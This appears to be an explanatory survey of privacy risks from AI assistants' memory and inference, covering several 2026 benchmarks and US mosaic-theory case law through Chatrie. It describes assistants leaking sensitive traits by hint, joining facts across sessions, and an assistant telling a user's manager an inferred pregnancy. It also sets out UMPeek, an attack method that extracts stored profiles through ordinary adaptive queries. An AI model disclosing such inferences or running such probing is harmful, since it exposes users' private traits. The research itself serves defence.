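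*Privacy Collapse* uses CIMemories to test models before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). Fine-tuning a model only to be more helpful made it worse at distinguishing necessary facts from inappropriate ones, so it could mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company could therefore make an assistant worse at protecting privacy while trying to improve something else.

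*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) rejects the benchmark as a main test because many of its memories make sense only beside others. For example, one profile names its user once and then refers to him as "he", so a later memory loses its meaning when separated from the first. Labels are also missing for a large part of the published data, which makes results hard to reproduce.

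CIMemories has a bigger limitation for Maya's case. It states its sensitive facts outright and checks whether the model repeats them, so an assistant that never wrote the word "pregnant" would pass.

### Messages that give away what they never state

An inferential leak is a message that never states a sensitive fact but lets its recipient work it out. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants produce such messages during routine tasks. They gave each of ten invented people 27 everyday memories and three records that point to one sensitive trait, such as having type 1 diabetes, being pregnant, being Muslim or being in financial distress. The assistant then answered a message about, for example, a hotel, a flight or a company dinner.

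The researchers scored only combinations in which a good reply needed nothing from the sensitive records. A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, played a curious recipient who read the assistant's reply and gave up to three open-ended guesses about the writer's private traits. The paper is inconsistent about whether this model also saw the message the assistant was answering. In one example, the assistant asks a travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge to store medical supplies, and the coordinator can guess diabetes.

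A recipient might guess a trait by luck, so the team repeated every run without the sensitive records and subtracted the rate at which the recipient still named the trait. The table gives results under an ordinary prompt and under one that told the assistant not to overshare. "Stated" means the reply used the trait's name or a synonym, and "guessed" refers to the recipient's first guess.

| Model | Stated, ordinary prompt | Guessed, ordinary prompt | Stated, privacy prompt | Guessed, privacy prompt |
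|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

Under the privacy prompt, three of the models almost never named the trait, but the recipient could still often guess it. Replies under that prompt met all of the task's requirements in 90% to 96% of cases, so a useful answer did not require the hints. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-6.1 Sol. Huang and colleagues also removed the traits' names from the memory, for example deleting "type 1 diabetes" from a tax record but leaving the list of glucose monitors and insulin. The recipient's success rate under the privacy prompt barely changed, from 21.0% to 20.6%.

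Several design choices make leaks look more common than they would be in daily life. The assistant wrote five replies for each case, and the case counted as a leak if any of the five revealed the trait, so the rate for a single message would be lower. The recipient was also told to look for private traits, unlike a busy hotel clerk. But Maya's manager sees her every day and would need fewer hints than a model reading one email.

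The line between stating and hinting is also debatable. For Judaism, a reply counts as stating the trait only if it contains "Jewish", "Judaism" or "Jew", so "keep kosher" counts as a hint. Mentioning carrying insulin on a plane also counts as a hint, though many people would say that both messages disclose the trait. Pregnancy gives better examples of leaks through inference, because cues such as fully cooked food, an aisle seat and non-alcoholic drinks would each mean little alone.

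Subtracting the lucky guesses guards against base rates, but the result doesn't show how much a guess should raise the recipient's estimate. Suppose the recipient names pregnancy for 22% of pregnant users and 1% of the others, a difference of 21 points. The guess is then 22 times as likely for a pregnant user, and it would raise Maya's chance of being pregnant from 4% to about 48%. If the rates were 31% and 10%, the difference would still be 21 points, but her chance would rise only to about 11%. (These rates are invented.) Maya's manager therefore can't judge from a 21% leak rate alone how far to trust the guess.

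### Joining facts from separate sessions

Most of the sensitive records in InferPriv name the trait, so the assistant has the secret from the start. The MemJoin benchmark, from *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing aggregation. Its 288 invented cases each spread the evidence over at least four sessions, none of which reveals the secret on its own.

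In the paper's opening illustration, a user asks the agent to note an appointment date. In another session the user mentions the booking code, and in a later one a public directory entry explains that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. Together, the three sessions show that the user is going to counselling, and where and when. The agent later gets an ordinary request, such as a packing list for the appointment, which it can fulfil without mentioning counselling. The researchers used a case only if none of three models could find the secret in any single session and at least two of them could find it in the complete history.

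Yang and colleagues ran the cases through six memory systems. The same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the answers and was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a leak if at least two of three answers linked the right person to the service, the place and the date. The leak rate was 5.9% to 13.9% with the memory systems, 22.9% when the model could read the complete transcripts, and zero without any history.

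The memory systems' lower leak rates don't show that they protect people better than transcripts do, because some of them had lost the evidence. LangMem kept all three details in only about 60% of runs, so part of its low leak rate came from forgetting, which would also make it a worse assistant.

Another test isolated the effect of links between records. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and codes that records shared with a different label each time they appeared, but left the service, place and date visible. The leak rate fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with the memory system A-Mem, and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, another memory system. The sensitive words all remained, but the model could no longer tell as easily that they concerned the same person. This is strong evidence that inspecting records one at a time misses much of the risk, as Sweeney found with columns in a table.

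MemJoin's results are weaker evidence about current products. The answering model completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks with the six memory systems, and the other models in the study were also small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters. Three models judged the answers, and people have not yet checked those judgements systematically. The cases are also logical puzzles whose clues prove the secret, whereas Maya's four facts only made pregnancy likely.

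### Reading a stored profile from an agent's choices

An assistant's choices may hint at private facts about its user even if its messages don't. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could reconstruct what an agent has stored about its user just by interacting with the agent. Unlike the recipient in InferPriv, this outsider is an attacker, but makes only ordinary requests. The attacker might be a collaborator or supplier who can message the agent but can't see its memory.

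The UMPeek method looks for choices the agent makes that the request left open. Suppose the attacker asks for restaurant suggestions without mentioning diet, and the agent leaves out places that specialise in meat. The user may be vegetarian. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the pattern holds, then asks for something different, such as catering, again without mentioning diet. If the agent chooses vegetarian food again, the guess gains support, but if it picks a meat-heavy menu, UMPeek drops the guess. The attacker chooses each new question based on the previous answer.

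Li and colleagues scored the attacks with F1, which combines the share of the attacker's claims that were correct with the share of the stored facts that the attacker found, with 1 as a perfect score. Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, with up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven existing attacks scored 0.100. On a smaller balanced sample, the first response alone scored 0.003. About 15 follow-up questions in a fixed order raised the score to 0.281, and about 15 that adapted to the answers raised it to 0.651. A message that reveals nothing by itself can therefore become informative after a dozen others, much as privacy loss accumulates across releases under differential privacy.

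The team also attacked three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon Web Services and Mem0, using at most three requests. Its attack scored 0.500 on average, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. Against OpenClaw, a complete personal assistant, the attack succeeded from the first ordinary response in all 25 cases.

These commercial tests are the closest this group of studies comes to real products, but the researchers filled the services with invented histories and counted only facts they knew the service had kept. The scores therefore measure how well an attacker can recover a fact once the service has stored it. The published examples are fairly harmless, such as an interest in travel photography or a liking for aquariums as a place to concentrate. Whether the method works equally well for illnesses is an open question, though a diet can point to a religion or a pregnancy.

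### How one disclosure leads to the next

The experiments so far treat the memory as fixed. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested whether an agent that uses its memory also causes people to reveal more, in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 simulated users, each given the 24 traits of a real respondent to a US census survey, including income, race, disability and health insurance. Each user had 80 conversations with a support agent.

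One version of the agent could read summaries of earlier conversations and the other started afresh each time. The software wrote summaries for both. At the end, the model behind the agent read all the summaries of a user's conversations and guessed the 24 traits. (The scores give less weight to traits that overlap, such as personal and household income.)

| Model behind the agent | Traits guessed correctly, with memory | Traits guessed correctly, without memory |
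|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60% | 55% |

A score of 56% partly reflects traits that are easy to guess, such as having health insurance or an internet connection, as most Americans do. The gap between the columns is better evidence, since both versions served the same users with the same requests and base rates affect both equally. The gap is modest, at five to eight points, and generally grew with the number of conversations. Early on, memory sometimes left less information to guess from, because users with a well-informed agent had shorter conversations.

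Kaneko and colleagues traced the gap to the agent's replies. In the memory version, 38% of replies mentioned a trait that the agent could know only from an earlier conversation, often by taking it for granted. In one example, a user mentions changing shifts, and in a later conversation the agent assumes the user works shifts. The user agrees and adds a detail, and the next summary records both. Users' opening messages, written before the agent had replied, revealed traits outright at almost the same rate in both versions (21.2% and 20.5%). After the agent had replied, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

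To test whether one round makes the next more likely, the researchers deleted the agent's mentions of some randomly chosen traits for ten conversations. The number of traits that users stated for the first time fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000. That drop was 2.3 times as large as expected if each mention affected only the user's next message.

Users had no good way to respond to a wrong guess. Correcting it revealed the right answer, and leaving it alone often meant that the agent recorded the wrong value and guessed it again. In a version where users avoided stating their traits, uninsured users refused to discuss health insurance more often than insured users did, by 14 percentage points. After a refusal, the model tended to guess that the person was uninsured, which exposed uninsured users and mislabelled insured ones. If Maya declined to explain her Tuesdays, her assistant could make a similar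 inference from her refusal.

A small trial with real people supports the simulation. Eight participants each had 30 conversations about their own lives and tried not to state any of eight traits, while the researchers switched the agent's access to memory on and off. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the eight traits for each participant, according to the participants. For every participant, more traits first became guessable with memory on than with it off. For seven of the eight, the model got at least one trait right that they didn't remember stating. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and the model could have guessed some traits, such as sex and age band, by chance.

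The researchers also tested telling the agent not to state, assume or ask users to confirm personal traits unless the user raised them. With this instruction, the traits that the model could guess fell to about the level without memory, and the agent stayed almost as useful.

### Products that people actually use

Evidence about agents in real use is thin. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, surveyed research on agent privacy and found no benchmark that runs an agent across all its data sources, such as files, databases and memory, under a single privacy policy. They list inference across sessions as one of the two risks with the least protection. An audit cited by Li and colleagues found inferred traits among the entries in ChatGPT's memory, which suggests that a widely used product stores conclusions as well as observations. That finding doesn't show how often the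 conclusions are right or how often ChatGPT acts on them.

Most of the experiments also told a model to infer. Staab's and Chen's teams asked for a profile, Kaneko's asked for 24 guesses, and Huang's told the recipient to look for secrets. These designs measure what a model can infer when told to. A proactive agent also has to notice that four calendar and chat entries belong together and decide to tell someone. It may do that more or less often than a prompted model would infer correctly. Gumbo, the assistant from Shaikh's team, drew conclusions unprompted but reported them only to the person they concerned.

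In all the memory experiments, too, the traits in question belonged to the agent's own user. None of these studies measured how often an agent tells one colleague, without being asked, what it has concluded about another.

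## The mosaic theory in United States courts

The mosaic theory is the legal idea that a collection of observations can invade privacy even if no single observation does. The name refers to a picture made of small tiles, each of which shows almost nothing. American judges have argued about aggregation since the 1970s, mostly in cases about spies and police trackers. The government used the idea first, to justify keeping documents secret, and criminal defendants later used it to challenge police surveillance. The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a bank robber's phone, left it unclear whether the theory is still needed.

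### A government argument for secrecy

In the 1970s, opponents of the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials, alleging that the National Security Agency had intercepted their international messages. The government refused to say whether it had, citing the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court when disclosure would endanger national security. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) accepted that the privilege covered even whether messages had been intercepted. One protester's name on a list of targets would mean little to most people, but a foreign analyst could combine many such facts to work out what the agency was watching. The judges compared modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic".

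The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). In the 1950s and 1960s the CIA had paid universities and other institutions for research into controlling human behaviour, including experiments with drugs. Two people asked for the names of the researchers and institutions under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names, and also any institution's name that might help an observer identify them.

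David Pozen, a legal scholar, accepted in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that small facts can combine in this way. He objected to how officials used the point after the attacks of September 2001. An agency can claim of almost any document that some adversary may hold the missing pieces. A judge can't test the claim, because nobody in court knows what the adversary holds. Pozen therefore wanted judges to examine such claims more closely. (According to Notice & Comment, a legal blog, the D.C. Circuit later concluded that the FBI might have to release its own views on how the theory applies to these requests.)

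Pozen's objection matters just as much when someone uses the theory to protect privacy. A rule covering every entry that might complete somebody's picture of Maya would cover almost everything, the same problem Solove identifies with lists of sensitive data.

### Public records in one place

The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a private citizen in *Justice Department v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS journalist and a press group asked the FBI for the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. Most of those events are on public record in a courthouse or local police station, so the journalists argued that Medico had no privacy left to protect.

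All nine justices agreed that the FBI could refuse. Justice Stevens wrote that records scattered around the country have a "practical obscurity" because finding them all is a lot of work, and that compiling them changes the privacy interest. He added that the purpose of the Freedom of Information Act is to show what the government is doing, and a private person's criminal history shows little about that.

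This argument does not need the word "mosaic", and it differs slightly from the one in *Halkin*. The rap sheet can harm Medico without supporting any new conclusion about him, because it removes the effort of gathering his records, which used to protect him. Maya's colleagues could likewise have searched the calendar and found that she had moved four Tuesday meetings, but few would have bothered. An assistant that reads everything removes that protection even before it infers anything.

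### The argument in Maynard

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have said that the police carry out a "search" when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The police usually need a warrant to search, and a judge should issue one only if there is probable cause to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime.

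The D.C. Circuit brought the mosaic theory into this area of law in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). The police suspected Antoine Jones, a nightclub owner, of dealing cocaine. They attached a GPS device to a Jeep he used and recorded its movements around the clock for four weeks, outside the terms of their warrant. Judge Douglas Ginsburg's reasoning has four steps:

1. Each trip is exposed. Anyone on the street can see the Jeep go past, so watching one trip is not a search.
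2. The whole reveals what no single trip does.
3. Nobody expects a stranger to collect the whole.
4. A person can therefore reasonably expect the whole to stay private, and the police conduct a search when they collect it.

The claim that each trip is exposed came from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search.

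Ginsburg gave an example close to Maya's to show that a series of trips reveals more than each trip alone. One trip to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but if she visits a baby supply shop a few weeks later, that "tells a different story". A month of trips can also show whether someone goes to church every week, drinks heavily or is having an affair. Citing both *Sims* and *Reporters Committee*, Ginsburg used the government's argument for keeping its own secrets against its tracking of a suspect.

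This step is hard to dispute as a statement about evidence, since multiplying the odds in Maya's case showed the same thing. Chief Judge Sentelle disputed whether it has any legal weight when he dissented from the full court's decision not to rehear the case. He argued that a driver's reasonable expectation of privacy on the road is zero, and that "the sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero". Each of Maya's records has some value as evidence, but Sentelle was adding up legal protection. He could accept all of the arithmetic in her case and still ask why a person should gain a right over the total without having a right over any part. The theory's supporters need to base that right on something other than the arithmetic.

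Ginsburg based the expectation of privacy on how people expect strangers to behave. Someone may notice a neighbour's car once, or follow it for an afternoon, but the chance that anyone will observe a month of its movements is "effectively nil". That can stop being true. A cheap tracker makes it easy to record a month of movements, and if people learn that the police use such trackers, they may come to expect to be tracked. An argument that rests only on prediction would then give them less protection as surveillance spread. The argument works better as a claim about what people are entitled to expect, but then a judge has to defend the entitlement, and the improbability of a month-long tail does not justify it.

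### Jones, Carpenter and records held by companies

The Supreme Court reviewed the tracking of Jones's Jeep in *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that a search had occurred. Justice Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical act of attaching the device, so the Court did not have to decide whether the month of data mattered.

In United States v. Jones, five justices in two separate opinions thought that long-term monitoring could violate reasonable expectations of privacy. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, said that short-term monitoring on public streets fits what people expect but that long-term monitoring, for most offences, does not. He did not say where the line fell, except that the police had crossed it before the fourth week, and he added that officers who were unsure could always get a warrant. Justice Sotomayor was concerned about what the government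 could learn about a person's beliefs and relationships by recording and combining their movements, and she thought that even short monitoring could reveal a great deal.

Sotomayor also questioned the third-party doctrine, the rule that people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a bank gave police a man's cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a telephone company gave them the numbers a man had dialled. In both cases, the Court found no search because the customer had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave almost everything in an assistant's memory unprotected from the police, since a company usually stores it.

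*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. While investigating a series of robberies, police obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to, with an average of 101 location points a day. The Court held, five to four, that this was a search. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their physical movements. He refused to apply the doctrine because the records were far more revealing than a list of phone numbers, and because nobody can live a normal life without a phone that creates them. The holding covered seven or more days of records, and the Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period is also a search.

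In *Carpenter*, the government argued that the location records were too vague to matter, since each placed Carpenter only somewhere in an area of up to four square miles. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", and that the police could combine the records with other information to deduce where Carpenter had been. Similarly, a company couldn't easily defend its assistant by arguing that no single record mentioned the sensitive fact.

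*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the clearest use of the mosaic argument after *Carpenter*. Baltimore had hired a company to fly planes over the city during the day and photograph about 90% of it every second. Each person appeared as a dot, too small to recognise. The police said that this made the programme harmless, and that nobody could follow a dot from one day to the next because the planes did not fly at night.

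The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected this by eight votes to seven. Most people begin and end the day at home, so an analyst can often identify a dot from the house it leaves. The police could also compare the images with street cameras and licence-plate readers. Sweeney re-identified the governor's medical records by a similar method. The judges considered what the data would show when combined with other sources. They distinguished short-term tracking, which officers could always do on foot, from longer tracking that exposes habits.

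### Where does the line fall?

Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, is the theory's best-known critic. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he pointed out that courts before *Jones* had always evaluated each step of an investigation separately. A judge would ask whether opening a bag was a search, then whether copying a number was. The mosaic theory requires the judge to consider the steps together, and Kerr listed the questions this raises. How long can the police watch someone before it becomes a search? Do two days of GPS data and two days of camera footage count as four days? Does the count start again after a break? If the police cross the line on the tenth day, does a court exclude evidence from all ten days or only from the last?

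Maya's example, with its invented figures, shows why these questions are hard. Suppose a rule allowed an assistant to collect facts until the chance of a sensitive conclusion passed 50%. In the order used earlier, the first three facts bring the chance of pregnancy to about 43%, and the handover request raises it past 50%. If Maya had asked for the handover first and moved her meetings last, the moved meetings would have done so instead. Which record crosses the limit would therefore depend on the order, even though the four facts together support the same conclusion. And if the company ran one assistant for calendars and another for chat, each might stay below 50% on its own.

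*Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), filed in *Chatrie*, argued that fifteen years of experience had confirmed the problem. Lower courts had divided on whether to recognise the theory, and those that did decided case by case whether something felt like a search. Any fixed limit invites evasion. If seven days of records need a warrant, the police can ask for six days and 23 hours, wait, and ask again. Kerr thinks these problems have a deeper cause: "The invasiveness of new facts always depends on what else we know." For the same reason, a filter can't reliably label the wine-tasting entry in advance.

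Kerr's point is stronger against the theory as a rule for police officers than against its account of the harm. An officer needs to know beforehand whether to get a warrant, and that is hard to judge under a test that depends on everything the police already know. The combined picture is just as revealing even when the test is hard to apply. A vague line is also less of a practical problem for police because, as Alito wrote in *Jones*, an officer in doubt can ask a judge, whereas a workplace assistant that is unsure whether it has gone too far has no judge to ask.

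In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), decided within weeks of the Baltimore case, the Seventh Circuit read the same precedents differently. Federal agents investigating methamphetamine dealing had mounted three cameras on utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house in Illinois and filmed the outside for about 18 months. The court held that this was not a search. Anyone passing could see the front of the house, and the judges doubted that the Supreme Court had required lower courts to use the mosaic theory. Even under that theory, they reasoned, the cameras filmed only one place, so they recorded who came to the house but not where Tuggle went.

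That distinction seems weak in this case, because a record of 18 months of visitors can reveal a great deal about someone who never leaves home. The judges were uneasy about such a long recording. They also noted that the *Katz* test is circular, because the more cameras people live with, the less privacy they can reasonably expect, and the more filming the police can do without a warrant. The same could happen at work. Once employees know that an assistant reads all their calendars and chats, an employer can say that they should have expected it to draw conclusions about them.

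### Chatrie: two hours is a search

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Camera footage and witnesses suggested he had been talking on a phone beforehand, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were inside a boundary at a certain time. At the time, Google kept such data for users who had turned on Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

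Google first gave the police unnamed records for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a one-hour period. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the boundary. It then supplied names for three of the nine. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight after it.

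On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. Kagan said that everything that mattered in *Carpenter* applied at least as strongly here. Location History is much more precise than phone-mast records and can show which floor of a building someone is on. It averages 720 points a day, compared with 101 in Carpenter's records.

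The government mainly argued that two hours of data reveal little about a person's life. Kagan disagreed because a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be private, and a geofence lets the police choose such a place and see who turns up.

She also rejected the government's view of the law. She wrote that the Court had never understood the Amendment's protection to begin only once an intrusion "goes too far". An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house, and the Court found a search in *Katz* although the police had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. Officers can't know beforehand what they will find, so whether they are conducting a search can't depend on the result. In a footnote, Kagan raised the same practical difficulties as Kerr, such as whether an officer bound by a six-hour limit could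 ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon, and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m.

Her next argument is the most useful one for thinking about an agent's memory. The police could choose their two hours from an archive of every user's movements. Limiting the extract did little to limit their power, because with hindsight they could pick exactly the hours that mattered. An assistant that selects four entries about Maya chooses them from everything the company stores about her. By analogy, using only four would not make the selection a small intrusion.

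The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, saying that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted users to turn it on and had warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. She noted that Google did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. Almost everything people do on a phone requires a similar choice. She compared Location History with emails, photos and calendar entries, which users reasonably regard as their own even though a company stores them. People do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

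### The other opinions and the question sent back

The Court did not decide whether the search was lawful. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to judge whether the warrant had probable cause and enough detail at each of its three steps. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further and found that the last two steps clearly failed, because the warrant let the police choose whom to look at more closely without returning to a judge. The police had first asked for more data on all 19 people and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

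Gorsuch wanted to drop the *Katz* test, which he finds impossible to apply. He concluded that Location History was one of Chatrie's "effects", the Amendment's word for personal property, because Chatrie could review, export and delete the records and Google had promised to guard them against unauthorised access. On this approach the number of records doesn't matter, just as the number of pages doesn't matter when someone takes a diary.

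Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the Court should not have answered the question because the police had relied on a warrant in good faith and Chatrie was almost certain to lose anyway. Justice Thomas joined that part. On the merits, Alito said that two hours around a credit union were nothing like the 127 days in *Carpenter*, and that the majority had removed every limit that made *Carpenter* a narrow decision. Justice Barrett joined much of his reasoning on the merits, though she did not object to *Carpenter* itself or to hearing the case.

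Alito's best point is that records that can be equally revealing now get different protection. Card payments can show someone's religion, politics and medical care as fully as a phone's location can, yet *Miller* still leaves bank records unprotected. He asked whether Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments are protected. He also noted that one company may now provide a person's phone plan, location services, payment system and shopping, and has reasons to combine the data. This makes it harder to treat each kind of record separately, and agents that connect to a person's email, bank and calendar make the problem worse.

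The ruling may do little for Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence from a defective warrant if the police reasonably relied on it, will almost certainly apply. Google has also moved Location History onto users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for it. Even where the police need a warrant, that requirement may offer little protection. Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and took a median of three minutes to review them.

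### Does anyone still need the mosaic theory?

None of the opinions in *Chatrie* uses the word "mosaic", so commentators have had to infer the decision's effect on the theory. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, thinks it "may spell the practical end" of the theory. Courts had struggled to say whether two days of data was too much, and now two hours is enough for a search. NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, tells its members that short-term surveillance gets no grace period. In *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the ruling surprising and expansive. The Court refused to separate short tracking from long, as his brief had asked. But Kerr had also argued that neither was a search of Chatrie's records, because Chatrie had opted in, and the majority decided that both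 were.

The theory now looks unnecessary for a phone's location. Collecting a couple of hours of location data already counts as a search, so a defendant doesn't have to show that many points add up to a picture. The theory still matters where a single observation has no protection. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the police in that case had watched only public roads. A photograph from a licence-plate reader also shows a car on a public road, so someone who objects to a year of such photographs will probably have to argue that together they amount to a search. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) explain in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* that the Court left plate readers, drones and face recognition for later cases. They think it would make no sense to protect people inside a clinic while letting the police track everyone who walks in and out of it.

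Lawyers for the police could use Kagan's sentence about intrusions that go "too far" to argue that quantity doesn't matter, so a thousand plate readings are no more a search than one. This is Sentelle's argument about zeros. The rest of the opinion makes that reading doubtful, because Kagan relied on the concurrences in *Jones* and worried about an archive that covered everybody's movements. But she did not say how a court should treat a large archive made entirely of unprotected observations.

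Maya's case is of that kind. Nobody would say that her manager invaded her privacy by learning that she had declined a trip. *Chatrie* protects phone location data from the first hour because the Court regards that data as private in itself, and no one regards a declined trip that way. Her complaint needs the older argument from *Maynard*, which makes it difficult to decide where to draw the line.

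### What carries over to private agents

The Fourth Amendment binds governments, so a private company doesn't violate it by reading its employees' calendars, however much its assistant infers from them. Public employers are bound by it, and in *Cunningham v. New York State Department of Labor* (2013), New York's highest court treated GPS tracking of a state employee's car as a search. The Amendment also applies when the police want what a private assistant has stored. Kagan's examples included calendars and emails, and Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) describes the ruling as sharply limiting the third-party doctrine. A user who wanted to keep the police out of a personal assistant's memory would therefore have a good argument.

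The stored inferences are a harder case than the calendar entries because the user didn't write them. Kerr argued in his brief that people have rights in files they put in a "virtual private locker" online, but that Location History didn't qualify, since Google created the records and users could probably do no more than delete them. A system's inference about its user looks similar. Kagan gave more weight to the fact that users consulted the records as a personal journal and could edit them, which would favour memory that users can open and correct. Neither approach helps Maya much, because the company holds the memory and, as Alito pointed out in a footnote, a person can't challenge a search by relying on somebody else's rights.

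A bigger obstacle is that Fourth Amendment law mostly regulates how the government gets information. Kagan quoted an older rule that a search is lawful or unlawful when it starts, and that what it turns up can't make it lawful. By the same logic, a troubling conclusion can't make lawful access unlawful. Maya's employer obtained all four records properly and in the ordinary course of work. Judges come closest to evaluating the conclusion when they apply the mosaic theory, which measures an intrusion by what the collection reveals. But the judges who used it in Baltimore and in *Maynard* were deciding whether the police could collect or open the data. They did not limit what someone may infer from records already in hand.

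An argument in Kerr's brief helps explain why this gap matters more for agents. Chatrie had complained that Google scanned millions of accounts to find 19. Kerr replied that a digital filter is "dumb" because it only checks each record for a match, so it exposes nothing about the people who don't match. That fairly describes a search by time and place, but a language model reading the same records can write down a new conclusion about anyone in them. If the size of the archive is harmless only because the filter is dumb, it becomes more worrying when a model reads the records.

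### Aggregation in suits against companies

People who want to sue a company have to use other law, mainly statutes and tort law, which lets private parties claim compensation from each other. Aggregation arguments appeared in tort law before *Halkin*. In *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader accused the carmaker of having him followed and questioning his acquaintances after he criticised its cars. New York's highest court said that watching someone in public could invade privacy if the watcher was overzealous, for example by getting close enough at a bank to see how much money he withdrew. Judge Breitel went further in a separate opinion, arguing that exhaustively monitoring and cataloguing a person's acts could invade privacy even though each act was public.

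*In re Facebook Internet Tracking* (2020) used similar reasoning about data. Many websites carried Facebook plug-ins, such as the "Like" button, which caused a visitor's browser to send Facebook the address of the page. Users alleged that this continued after they logged out of Facebook, that Facebook matched the addresses to their identities, and that it used the resulting profiles to sell advertising. They sued for intrusion upon seclusion, among other claims. To win on that claim in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant intruded on a matter in which the plaintiff had a reasonable expectation of privacy, in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive.

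The Ninth Circuit revived much of the case, including the intrusion claim, after a trial judge had dismissed it. The judges considered how much data Facebook had allegedly collected and what it could do with the collection. By joining browsing records to profiles that might list a person's job, politics and religion, the company had gained what they called a "cradle-to-grave profile". They cited *Carpenter*, a case about the police, to explain why new technology can make intrusions on private life worse. A single visit to a news site or a clinic's web page would have been a much weaker basis for a suit.

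The decision doesn't go as far as Maya would need. The Ninth Circuit held only that the users' allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue, and said it could not decide at that stage whether the tracking was highly offensive. Facebook settled for $90 million in 2022, so no jury decided the question. The case also concerned secret collection. Facebook's help pages had suggested that it would not receive this data from logged-out users, and the judges gave that a lot of weight. Maya knew that her company kept her calendar and messages, and may well have read a notice saying that an assistant would use them. She would have to persuade a court that the intrusion occurred later, when the assistant combined the four records and wrote to her manager.

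## Contextual integrity: judging an inference by where it flows

The theory of contextual integrity offers one explanation of what goes wrong when the assistant writes to Maya's manager. It holds that people respect someone's privacy when information about that person flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory to address surveillance in public places. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that the leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about street cameras and shopper cards, which record things people do openly.

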